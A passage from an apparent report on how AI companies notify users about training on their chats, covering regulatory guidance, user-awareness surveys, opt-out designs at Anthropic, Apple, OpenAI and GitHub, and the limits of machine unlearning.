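| Blocking pop-up | Everyone who opens the service | People who have stopped using it | Until the user chooses, or until a deadline if the company lets them postpone |

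In Europe, training on user data is too large a change for a company to make by silently editing its privacy policy. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), companies should announce substantial changes in a separate message that most recipients will notice. The regulators consider it unfair to tell users to keep checking the policy themselves. They want users to hear about a fundamental change well before it takes effect, but they don't set a number of days.

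An e-mail can reach people who no longer open the app, but what they learn from it depends largely on its first lines. According to heise online's *AI training with user data*, Meta's 2024 e-mail began, "We are currently preparing to expand AI at Meta to your region". Someone who stopped reading there would have learned about a coming product but nothing about their own posts.

Anthropic used a pop-up to tell users about its 2025 change. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, existing users could put off choosing a training setting until 8 October, after which they had to choose one to keep using Claude. A pop-up lets a company record that it appeared for each user, but not whether the user read it.

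The best channel depends on whose data the company wants. Anthropic trains only on new or resumed chats, so it needs to tell people who open Claude, and a pop-up reaches them. Meta also wanted old public posts, some by people who hadn't logged in for years. E-mail was the only one of the four channels likely to reach them. None of the four reliably reaches people who appear only in other people's posts.

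#### How much time users really have

A user's time to react starts when they see the notice, which may be long after the company sends it. Suppose a social network adds an entry to its notification list on 15 April and starts training on 27 May. Someone who logs in every day has six weeks to decide, while someone who logs in on the first of each month sees the entry on 1 May and has 26 days. Someone who next logs in on 1 June finds out after training has begun. The company can avoid this by leaving each user's data out of training until that user has seen the notice.

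Meta's 2025 deadline for objecting shows why the start date matters. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained in a letter to Meta that the deadline limited a right that the GDPR lets people exercise at any time. But on the day training began, the Hamburg data protection authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that they could still object at any time.

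Users could object later, but *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, advice from the German university RPTU, explained that a late objection would cover only content published from then on and that earlier posts would remain available for training. If that was Meta's practice, it was stricter than the technology required, because Meta could still leave old posts out of its next model.

### What Meta's users in Germany remembered

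Meta had promised to notify users in the app and by e-mail, with a link for opting out, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*. To find out how well this had worked, noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Facebook and Instagram users in Germany in June 2025, shortly after training began. noyb (2025) published the results in August.

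In the poll, only 7% of respondents wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, and 66% did not want it to. Support was 10% among men and 4% among women. Of all respondents, 27% had not heard of the plan. Of the 665 Instagram users, 60% did not recall the notification in the app. Among Facebook users, 39% remembered the e-mail. That share ranged from 21% among people aged 16 to 30 to 48% among those over 60.

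Many more people had heard of the plan than remembered Meta telling them about it. News coverage probably explains much of the difference, as noyb suggests. Journalists still report such changes. When Meta introduced new terms in October 2026, Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, told readers of the technology site 404 Media that they could object "for now". A smaller company can't count on journalists to publicise its notice.

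#### How far to trust the figures

noyb had a stake in the result. It was still considering a class action, and its press release calculated that damages of €500 per user would come to about €137 billion. Meta rejected noyb's accusations and called itself "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). An outside pollster offers some protection against biased sampling and counting, but the client can still influence which questions it asks.

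The question used the word "want", and few people actively want a company to use their data for something that brings them no obvious benefit. More than 7% might have said they would accept it, so the 66% who said no are better evidence of opposition than the 7% who said yes.

noyb's press release also handles some figures loosely. It estimates that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard about the training, but 27% of its 274 million users would be about 74 million. Either number assumes that users everywhere in the EU knew as much as those in Germany, where consumer groups had taken Meta to court. The release also presents the age figures as if they described awareness in general, when they concern the Facebook e-mail.

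People's memory is an imperfect measure of whether they received a notice. The poll took place weeks after Meta sent its messages, and people forget e-mails they have read. Others may believe they received a notice they only saw in the news. Meta could check its records of how many e-mails it delivered and how many users opened the list of notifications. These records can be wrong too, since some mail programs register a message as opened when nobody has looked at it.

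Even with these errors, the recall figures count against Meta. Under the regulators' guidelines, most recipients should notice the message, but about four in ten remembered one. More than half may have noticed it, but Meta would need its own data to show that. Recall was about equally low for e-mails and for entries in a notification list, so the poll gives no reason to prefer e-mail.

#### Can a poll show what users could reasonably expect?

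noyb argues that people who had not heard of the plan could have had no reasonable expectations about it. That makes the legal test, which forms part of the weighing under legitimate interest, too simple. The test asks what a person in the user's position could expect, and some people miss things that they could well have foreseen. What people want is even further from the question. Someone can dislike targeted advertising and fully expect to see it.

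The finding that 73% had heard of the plan doesn't settle the question in Meta's favor either. The poll measured what people knew in June 2025, not what they expected when they posted holiday pictures in 2012. Pollsters could get better evidence by showing people an old post and asking what they had thought might happen to it, although few could answer reliably after so long.

A poll is more useful for testing the factual assumptions behind a legal argument. The Cologne court, which ruled before this survey took place, assumed that an average user could easily object. Researchers could test that assumption by asking users to find and complete the objection form.

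Both sides of the dispute over opt-in can use these figures. For noyb, they show that Meta would not get consent if it asked. They also give some support to Meta's argument that volunteers would be unrepresentative. If men and women used Meta's services in equal numbers and answered a real request as they answered the poll, about seven in ten volunteers would be men.

### How many chatbot users know about training

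Chatbot users depend more on what the company tells them than social network users, who had headlines to alert them. Surveys of what chatbot users know give very different results. Malki and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Grosse and Ebert (2025) also used Prolific for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They started with a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults and questioned those who used chatbots every week. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) comes from a search company that sells a private chat service competing with the big chatbots.

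| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malki and colleagues | 211 people in Britain who used chatbots at least monthly | Had they heard before the survey that a company trains its models on a user's chat history? | 76% had |
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly, June and July 2024 | Did they know that their own data could be used to improve a model? | 36% did, 54% did not, and 10% believed that it was not used |
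| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, including people who don't use AI, June 2026 | Did they know that most chatbots train on conversations by default? | 53% did not or were unsure |

The gap between the two British surveys is too large to be due to chance. Education doesn't explain it, because about 70% of both groups had a degree. Nor does chatbot use, because Grosse and Ebert's participants used chatbots more often but reported knowing less. The most likely cause is how the questions were worded. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start of their survey, then described what happens to "a user's" chats and asked whether people had come across the idea. Saying yes to that is easier than saying you knew what happens to your own chats. A company that wants to report high awareness can do so by asking the easier question.

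The surveys agree more closely on the opt-out. Most British users in these samples didn't know they could opt out of training. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 29% knew. In Grosse and Ebert's, 14% knew and another 77% were unsure.

#### Why only 7% had opted out

Only 15 of the 211 participants (7%) told Malki and colleagues that they had opted out of training. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. A company might take such a low rate as a sign that its users are content.

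Lack of awareness explains much of why so few people opted out, since seven in ten didn't know about the option. But the researchers report that three quarters of those who did know hadn't used it either. They give the count as 41 of 61, which is two thirds, but 15 people opting out would leave 46 of 61, so the three quarters figure is probably right and the count is a mistake.

Some of those people may not have minded. Of the ten possible risks Malki and colleagues asked about, training worried participants least, and 74% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Training may have seemed harmless by comparison, though, because the other nine scenarios included a chatbot tricking someone into revealing bank details. DuckDuckGo reports that 58% were uncomfortable with training and presents this as the reaction of people who have learned about the practice, but it sponsored the research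 and would like people to be uncomfortable.

If silence counted as agreement, 93% of Malki and colleagues' participants would have agreed to training, but only 7% of noyb's respondents wanted it. These are the two best-known figures in this area, and they come from surveys that covered different services and countries. Even so, the contrast shows that a company can learn little about what users want from the number who leave a setting alone.

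### What people think an opt-out does

Users who know about the opt-out may still misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings screen, modelled on real chatbots but without a brand, and asked for the most likely effect of opting out:

- 54% correctly chose the answer that the company would stop using their data for future training, but that models would keep what they had already learned.
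- 36% thought the company would also remove what its models had learned from them.
- 10% thought the company would go on training on their data.

With three answers to choose from, some of the 54% must have guessed correctly. But guessing can't explain why more than three times as many people mistakenly expected removal as expected nothing to change. Many people seem to think of training data as a file that the company can delete. Almost half also expected deleted chats to be removed from the model within a few days. These users have less reason to opt out early because they believe they can undo everything later.

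Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a more basic misunderstanding in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls, and rated how each control would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel.

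Participants rated the training opt-out as the least protective control. The odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Several participants said they didn't know what training meant. One was unsure whether it "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others understood the control but doubted that it would work, or disliked learning that the company could profit from their distress.

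Kwesi and colleagues write that the opt-out decreased perceived protection. But their statistical model compares the opt-out with the deletion button, so the result shows that an opt-out reassures people less than deletion does, not that they would feel safer without one. The confusion may also be more widespread than the study suggests, because the researchers excluded anyone who picked the wrong definition for two or more controls. That is sensible when comparing opinions about controls, but it removes some of the people who understood least.

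Participants read only a one-sentence explanation that they could decide whether the company trained its model on their chats. Many real settings come with little more detail. A company could answer the participant's question by adding a few words to explain that training changes the model everyone uses.

### Whether being told makes a difference

If users read so little and misunderstand so much, a company may wonder whether giving notice is worthwhile. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate 30 short scenarios each, for a total of 9,000 ratings. In each scenario, someone shared their chats with an organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, whether anyone had removed personal information, and whether the user had been asked, told or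 neither.

Scenarios in which nobody told the user scored about 4 points lower for appropriateness, on a scale from 0 to 100, than scenarios in which the organisation asked for consent beforehand. Telling users without asking scored only 0.4 points lower than asking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training future AI models was rated no less acceptable as a purpose than improving the user's experience or fighting terrorism.

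This modestly supports notices. Secrecy lowered ratings, but the average across all scenarios was only 38, so most people disliked the sharing whether or not they knew about it. In the same survey, 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Companies shouldn't take the result as proof that users don't care about consent, because people who judge 30 similar paragraphs in a row may overlook the difference between "asked" and "informed". The scenarios also concerned sharing chats with an organisation, which may bother people more than training by a company that already has them.

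Complaints show how secrecy feels to the people affected. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for harms that people attributed to AI. It found about 575,000 posts describing such harms and sorted 8,091 of them (1.4%) into a category for training without consent. Most of the researchers work at Google, which itself trains on users' chats.

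Several of the examples, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, describe people finding out late. One person had just discovered that posts and comments on a platform had been used to train AI for two years. Another planned to leave an e-mail provider after 20 years because it had switched on a training permission without saying so. A third had noticed that privacy settings changed back after updates, and so kept a dated list of them.

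The count is weak evidence of how common such feelings are. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public, and people who never noticed a change don't post about it. The category also includes artists who object to companies copying their work from the web. When the researchers checked a sample, about three in ten of the posts the model had picked out were not about AI harms. The posts are better evidence of what angers people, and much of that anger is about the company's silence.

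### A test for a company's own notice

A company can test whether its notice works before sending it. Mondaq's *WP29 published the guidelines on transparency* reports that the EU regulators' guidelines suggest user-testing different ways of informing people before "going live". The guidelines don't prescribe a test or a pass mark, so the numbers below are suggestions.

Take the chatbot company whose rewritten clause appeared in the previous section. It trains on chats from 1 June 2026 onward unless the user turns training off. It should show the notice to 400 users on the device they normally use, take it away, and then ask:

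| Question | Correct answer | Falsely reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| If you change nothing, will we train on a chat you type tomorrow? | Yes | No |
| Will we train on a chat you typed in March 2026? | No | None |
| If you turn training off today, what happens to what our models have already learned from your chats? | It stays in those models | We remove it |
| Which chatbot does the training change? | The one everybody uses | Only mine |
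| Could one of our staff or contractors read a chat of yours? | Yes | No |

Every question should include "I'm not sure" as an answer, so that people don't have to guess. The company should also ask each person to find the setting and turn training off without help.

The company should draw the 400 users it surveys at random from its own accounts, in every language it offers, and include older people, people who rarely log in and, if it admits them, teenagers. It should exclude its employees, who know too much, and people who take surveys for a living, who read more carefully than most. Another 200 users should answer the same questions without seeing the notice. If they do just as well, the users who saw the notice learned nothing from it. The company must also keep the responses of people who get several answers wrong, because the survey is meant to test how clear the notice is.

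The notice fails if fewer than 80% of the people tested answer any one question correctly, or if fewer than 80% manage to turn training off. It also fails if more than 10% choose a falsely reassuring answer, even if the rest do well. False reassurance has its own limit because people who wrongly believe they are safe may type things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, while those who wrongly believe the company uses their chats may just be needlessly careful. The invented settings screen in Malki and colleagues' survey would fail on both counts, with 54% correct and 36% falsely reassured, although a full notice would have told their participants more.

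With 400 people, chance can move a result of 80% by about four points either way. A company that scores 78% should still rewrite the sentence and test again, because that takes far less effort than defending to a regulator a decision not to.

Even a clear notice doesn't inform people who never see it, so the company needs a second check, two weeks after sending the notice and before any training starts, to find out whether people noticed it. It should ask another 400 account holders, "Have we told you about any change in the past month? What was it?" After they answer, it should show them a list of possible changes that includes one it never made. If 10% claim to remember the invented change, some of those who claim to remember the real one are probably mistaken too.

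A notice fails the survey check if fewer than half of respondents can say that it was about training, because regulators want most recipients to notice. The real share is probably lower than the survey suggests, since people who ignore the company's e-mails will also ignore its questionnaire. If the notice fails, the company should send it again through another channel and postpone training. It should agree on this rule before it sees the results and before anyone books the computers for the training run.

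## Offering the choice: defaults, buttons and what an opt-out stops

A user who has read and understood a training notice still needs a way to accept or refuse. The company decides what happens if the user does nothing, how many clicks each answer takes and which chats the answer covers. Anthropic and Apple made these decisions very differently in screens they introduced a year apart.

### Anthropic's pop-up

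From 28 August 2025, existing Claude users saw a window headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". The Verge, a technology site, described it in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025). The window showed the date the new terms would take effect and a large black "Accept" button. Smaller print under the button was about using chats and coding sessions to "train and improve Anthropic AI models", and the switch beside it was already on. Users could postpone the decision with a "Not now" button.

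Allowing training took one click, on "Accept", while refusing took two, because the user had to turn the switch off first. Anyone who pressed "Accept" just to get back to a conversation agreed to both the new terms and training.

Users could at first put off the decision until 28 September. Anthropic then moved the deadline to 8 October, which its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists as a minor change. The extension gave users 41 days to decide instead of 31, and early articles still show the old date. Users who selected "off" kept their access to Claude.

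The training switch also determined whether Anthropic kept chats for five years or 30 days. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety improvements. Users who didn't mind training but disliked five-year storage couldn't choose one without the other. They could only delete individual conversations, which kept those out of future training, or use incognito chats, which Anthropic doesn't train on regardless of the setting.

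#### Opt-in or opt-out

Anthropic describes this as a choice to take part. Its help page mentions users who choose to allow training, then people who do so "by otherwise explicitly opting in", for example by joining a tester programme. The word "otherwise" implies that people who accepted the pop-up had also explicitly opted in. This description has some merit, because Anthropic did not start training on anyone's chats before they answered the pop-up, and users eventually had to answer it to keep using Claude.

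Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls Anthropic's new policy an opt-out. Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online terms, compared the new policy with the old one. Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on, but now it could do so unless they turned the setting off.

"Opt-out" fits better than "opt-in", because the data of users who give the matter no thought ends up in the training set. More exactly, it is a compulsory choice with one answer already filled in. In Europe, the label matters less than the legal ground for using the data. According to Wheeler, the revised policy refers to a legitimate interest in making sure that AI has "a positive impact on society", and that ground doesn't require an opt-in.

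### Apple's setup screen

Apple released iOS 27, its new iPhone software, on 14 September 2026, with an assistant called Siri AI. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that people who turn on the assistant see a screen titled "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". Apple asks for permission on this screen to collect text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate and use them to improve its foundation models and Siri. The two buttons are "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now".

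Each answer takes one tap, and the first button is labeled with what the user would share. Nobody shares anything under this setting because they overlooked a switch.

Apple had asked a similar question before. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* describes the earlier setting, which let users allow the company to store and review samples of their requests in order to improve Siri, Dictation and a few related features. Miller points out that the data is the same and that training foundation models is new, so Apple was right to ask again.

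The screen also has two weaknesses. It offers "Not Now" rather than "No", which leaves open how often Apple will ask again, and choosing "Not Now" doesn't stop all collection. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, in wording from before iOS 27, the company stores transcripts of Siri requests by default and may review a subset of them. People who agree can withdraw later in the settings, as AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains.

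A careful opt-in can still depart from earlier assurances. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes the journalist Amber Neely, who wrote that Apple had previously told customers it did not need their data. Neely also found it unclear whether the "review personnel" who may read the transcripts are employees or contractors.

European regulators may not have had much chance to judge the screen. Apple said in June 2026 that it had no timeline for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU (Apple, 2026).

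### Switches in a settings menu

Many companies add a switch to a menu and leave users to find it, instead of showing them a screen where they have to choose.

#### ChatGPT

In April 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT users keep their chats out of training by turning off their chat history, according to Roth in *OpenAI will let you turn off your chat history in ChatGPT*. This early version of the control drew criticism because users who opted out also lost their list of past conversations.

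Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users during this period. Most didn't know they could opt out, which is consistent with the larger surveys in the previous section. The researchers called the link between privacy and chat history a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people away from a choice they might otherwise make.

OpenAI had no technical need to link chat history to training. Users could already file a request on its privacy portal to stop training on their chats while keeping their history. Li, one of the researchers behind the interviews, wrote in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy* (2025) that this more flexible control was hard to find and use. OpenAI added a separate training switch to the settings in the spring of 2024, as *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* (Beebom,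 2024) reported on 1 May.

The criticism about chat history is out of date. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans can now turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in Settings, under Data controls, and still keep their history. The setting applies on both web and phone for people who are signed in, but only in the browser where they changed it for people who aren't.

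The switch's name makes clear that training changes the model everybody uses, but it leaves out the word "training" and makes refusing sound slightly selfish.

OpenAI also has a separate opt-out for sharing data with other companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI don't clearly link to forms for this kind of opt-out from their home pages or privacy policies (*AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers*, 2026). A user who finds one form may easily believe it covers both training and data sharing.

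#### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, changed the default for its coding assistant, which is also called Copilot but is separate from the chatbot. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, announced that GitHub would train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users from 24 April unless they opted out. The change did not affect Business and Enterprise customers. For users in the European Economic Area and Britain, GitHub relies on legitimate interest.

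GitHub handled earlier refusals well by automatically keeping developers opted out if they had already told the company not to collect this data for product improvement. A company can safely apply an old refusal to a new use, but it needs to ask again before applying an old agreement, as Apple does on its screen.

GitHub's announcement describes participation as a choice, using the phrases "Should you decide to participate" and "If you choose to help us", although developers who never open the settings also participate. Anthropic's users, by contrast, had to press a button.

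Developers could also misread what GitHub promises about private repositories, the folders of code that only invited people can open. GitHub doesn't train on their contents "at rest", meaning while the code is just stored. But when a developer uses Copilot on a private file, GitHub may collect the code around the cursor, the file names and the structure of the repository. Enterprise-owned repositories are exempt, but a freelancer who uses Copilot on a personal account to fix a small shop's website may pass the shop's code to GitHub.

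GitHub offers more evidence than most companies that interaction data is useful. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and it reports, without giving figures, that users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. A sceptic might ask why GitHub needs everyone's data if employees' data worked. GitHub answers that the public's code is more varied.

| Screen or setting | If the user does nothing | To allow training | To refuse training |
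|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pop-up, 2025 | No training on new chats, but no access to Claude after 8 October | Press "Accept" | Turn off the switch, then press "Accept" |
| Apple's setup screen, 2026 | No sharing under this setting | Tap "Share Audio and Text" | Tap "Not Now" |
| ChatGPT's switch, late 2026 | OpenAI may train on chats | Nothing | Find the switch and turn it off |
| GitHub Copilot's setting, 2026 | GitHub may train from 24 April | Nothing | Find the setting and turn it off |

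### What a default does to the numbers

Suppose a service has 1,000 users and 7% of them change the default setting, whichever it is. If training is on by default, 70 people opt out and the company trains on data from the other 930. If training is off by default, 70 people opt in and the company trains only on their data. The company gets data from about 13 times as many people when training is on by default, although the same number of users change the setting in both cases.

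In both cases 930 people have done nothing, and the company knows very little about what they want. To opt out, a person has to object to training, know about the setting, and then find it and finish the job:

Opt-outs = people who object × share who know about the setting × share of those who finish

Very different groups of users can produce the same 70 opt-outs:

| People who object | Share who know | Share of those who finish | Opt-outs | Objectors whose data the company still uses |
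|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 70 | 0 |
| 350 | 40% | 50% | 70 | 280 |
| 700 | 25% | 40% | 70 | 630 |

A company that sees only the 70 can't tell which row describes its users. The same is true of an opt-in, where 70 volunteers may be the only people willing to help, or 700 may be willing but most never saw the invitation. The two 7% figures in the previous section are therefore compatible.

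The default also affects how hard a company tries to explain the setting. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and a clearer notice doubles the share who change the setting from 7% to 14%. If users have to opt in, the number of contributors rises from 70 to 140, so the company has a strong reason to improve its notice. If they have to opt out, the number falls from 930 to 860, or about 8%, which gives the company a small reason to leave the notice as it is.

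#### Measuring the effect of a preset

Requiring users to choose gets an answer from everyone who stays, but a preset can bias the answers. A company can measure this by showing mock screens to two random groups of test users, with the switch preset to on for the first group and off for the second. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second finish with the switch on. If nobody changes the switch just because it was preset, then 30% want training on, 20% want it off, and the remaining 50% keep whichever setting they are given. A company that used the first screen and announced that 80% of its users had agreed would be counting as supporters the 50% who would have kept either setting.

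A fairer screen has no preset choice. The chatbot company from the earlier examples, which trains on chats from 1 June 2026, could show two buttons of the same size and colour, "Train on my new chats" and "Don't train on my new chats". It should put them on a different screen from the new terms of service and state beside each button how long it will keep the chats. It should also not train on the chats of people who close the window without choosing. Because the company relies on legitimate interest, the GDPR doesn't strictly require all of this. The company would get less data than from a preset switch, but it could say that the people whose chats it trains on chose to allow it.

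### What an opt-out leaves untouched

Turning training off doesn't delete anything. OpenAI keeps saved chats in the user's history, where a security failure could still expose them. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) combines news of a leak with advice on opting out of training. That advice is useful, but someone worried about leaks should also delete what they don't need.

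An opt-out may not cover chats stored before it. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on "new conversations", and GitHub stops collecting "from that point forward". Under that wording, a chat from March could still be used for training in December, even if the user opted out in June. A company can avoid this by checking the setting when it assembles the training data, as the chatbot company promised in its rewritten clause.

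One switch may not cover the whole product either. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control for sharing data. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another for the files and other context it works with, and neither the main switch nor the privacy portal changes it. A temporary chat stays out of training unless the user saves it, in which case it follows the main setting.

#### Chats flagged for safety

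Anthropic has a good reason to train its misuse detectors on flagged conversations even after an opt-out. People who want help with fraud can opt out too, and a detector trained only on chats from users who hadn't opted out would miss much of the misuse it is meant to catch. But automated systems sometimes flag harmless conversations. If a novelist who has opted out asks how a poisoner might avoid suspicion, the conversation could be flagged and used for training without the novelist knowing.

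OpenAI makes a similar exception for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive security work. Even if these users have switched training off, OpenAI may train on their Daybreak sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. The users can at least know in advance which sessions the exception covers.

#### Chats sent as feedback

When a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, and so may Anthropic. If someone writes 40 messages to ChatGPT about their divorce and then presses thumbs down because the last reply got a date wrong, OpenAI may train on all 40, although the user probably thought they were reporting one mistake.

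Anthropic at least doesn't combine such feedback with the person's other chats. Companies need some context to understand a complaint, but they could ask people who have opted out whether to send the whole conversation or only the last reply.

#### Copies that reviewers have seen

Opting out doesn't withdraw a chat that a reviewer has already read. An older version of Apple's *Ask Siri, Dictation & Privacy* allowed the company to keep reviewed requests for more than two years, without the random identifier that had linked them to a device.

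Removing the identifier protects the user if somebody steals the file, but it makes it hard for the company to find that user's requests and delete them. The same difficulty affects training data. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI may keep content in its training sets if it separated that content from the account before the user asked for deletion. A request to remove a chat is therefore more likely to work if the user makes it early.

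#### People in someone else's chats

When a tenant's chat includes a letter that mentions their landlord, the company applies the tenant's training setting to the chat, even if the landlord has opted out of training on every chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues found such details in real conversations. They started with about 50,000 ChatGPT histories that people had shared through a browser extension between December 2022 and March 2023, and read 200 of them closely. Users had disclosed other people's personal information as well as their own. The researchers chose many conversations full of personal details, so their sample can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

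Anthropic has a separate Non-User Privacy Policy for people who don't have an account, but a landlord whose tenant has written about him in a chat would find it hard to use the rights it describes. Even if he suspects that the chat exists, he has to give the company his name and address so that it can search for them, and the tenant may have written only "my landlord". Filters that remove names before training protect him better than any setting because he doesn't have to do anything.

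### Why a model can't easily forget one person

Deleting a chat from a training set is simple if the company can still find it, but removing its effect from a finished model is much harder. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it, so the effect of a single chat isn't stored separately.

A toy model with a single number shows the problem. The number starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's own value. The tenant's chat has the value 8, so the number moves from 0 to 4. The next person's chat has the value 4, so the number stays at 4. If the tenant then asks the company to remove their chat, subtracting the 4 it added leaves 0. But a model that had never seen the tenant's chat would have ended at 2. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the tenant's chat also changed how far the next person's chat moved the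 number.

A large language model has billions of parameters and goes through an enormous number of training steps. The reliable way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed a way to reduce the computation needed to retrain a model when someone's data is removed. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If one person's data is all in one of 20 parts, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models. This helps less when many people request removal at once. With 100 requests spread at random, any given part has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of being unaffected, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models. Each model also learns from much less text,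 which is a serious drawback for a chatbot.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted information. To test them, Maini and colleagues created *TOFU* (2024), a set of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They trained models on all 200, then tried to make the models forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could compare the results with a model that had never read about those authors. None of the methods they tried worked well.

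A model that seems to have forgotten information may still retain it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the numbers that make up such models, a routine way to save memory. Before the rounding, models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Afterwards, they retained 83%, because the methods had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding largely cancelled the change.

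These experiments used small models and information the researchers had deliberately added. A single chat among trillions of words may leave no trace that anyone could recover, in which case there is little to remove. But the company can't easily prove that to the tenant, because a thousand failed attempts to extract a name from a model don't rule out a later success.

Precautions before training are more dependable than fixes afterwards. Besides filtering out personal details, a developer can use differentially private training, which limits how much any one example or person can influence the model but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. After training, the developer can block certain names from the model's answers, but this doesn't change the model itself. Someone who opts out today mostly has to wait for the company to replace its current models, and traces of their data may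 remain if the company builds the next model from the old one.

### Did ChatGPT's switch turn itself back on?

Because training is hard to reverse, a training switch that doesn't stay off can do lasting damage. In September 2026 some ChatGPT users reported that theirs hadn't stayed off. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous site critical of AI, collected the reports and OpenAI's replies.

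The reports came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user, who had "made a careful note" of when they turned the setting off, later found it on again. So did another who had turned it off the week before, and a third found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

OpenAI's best-known reply was to a complaint about having two opt-outs, and it has no bearing on whether the switch in the app stays off. On 9 September, the developer Edoardo Contente argued that having one opt-out in the app and another on the privacy portal made it seem that using only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that the company respected the choice wherever users made it. OpenAI's documentation supports him on that point.

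An OpenAI employee replied in the forum discussion that the company takes "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy", but didn't explain the reports.

The user who wrote down the date gives better evidence than someone relying on memory, but none of these accounts establishes what happened. People whose setting had changed were more likely to post than people whose setting hadn't. Some may have looked at another account, or at a browser where they weren't signed in, for which OpenAI stores the choice separately. A bug that resets the switch after an update or a change of plan could also explain several of the reports, without any intention to collect more data. Tsai posted in 2022 about a similar bug that opted users back in to sharing Siri recordings.

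The reports justify an investigation, but not the accusation that OpenAI deliberately turned the setting back on. OpenAI is best placed to investigate, since its systems may well have recorded when each account's setting changed and from which device. If there was a fault, OpenAI would also need to check whether it trained on chats from the affected period, because those users would have looked like people who had never opted out.

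Users have few ways to check whether their training setting has changed. They can keep a dated screenshot of the switch and also file an opt-out request on OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says the request is sufficient on its own. A company could show the date of the last change beside the setting and e-mail users whenever training is switched from off to on.

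## Reading a notice: questions to ask, and notices that were misread

People who want to know what a company does with a particular chat usually have to work it out from the company's own pages. Some overlook a plain statement about training because it comes under a heading about activity history. Others find an ordinary copyright clause and conclude that the company is training a chatbot on their holiday photos. A reader can avoid most of these mistakes by asking eight questions in this order:

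1. Which account and which country does the text cover?
2. Which data does it cover?
3. What does the company use the data for?
4. What happens if the user does nothing?
5. How long does the company keep the data?
6. Who reads it?
7. What do the settings leave out?
8. Which document prevails if two of them disagree?

The first question is which type of account the notice covers, because a company may train on chats from personal accounts but not on those from business accounts. A reader who opens the notice for the wrong type of account could get the other seven answers wrong too.

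### The questions applied to Gemini

Suppose a freelance translator in Spain has a personal Google account and wants to paste a client's contract into Gemini.

#### Account and data

The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated on 13 October 2026, covers signed-in users. Google's general privacy policy covers signed-out chats. An administrator controls the activity settings on work and school accounts, according to a separate Google help page. Google doesn't train on chats in qualifying business editions without the customer's permission, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). The community found no privacy document for Google's paid consumer plans and inferred that the same rules apply to paid and free chats. Buying a subscription therefore probably wouldn't help the translator.

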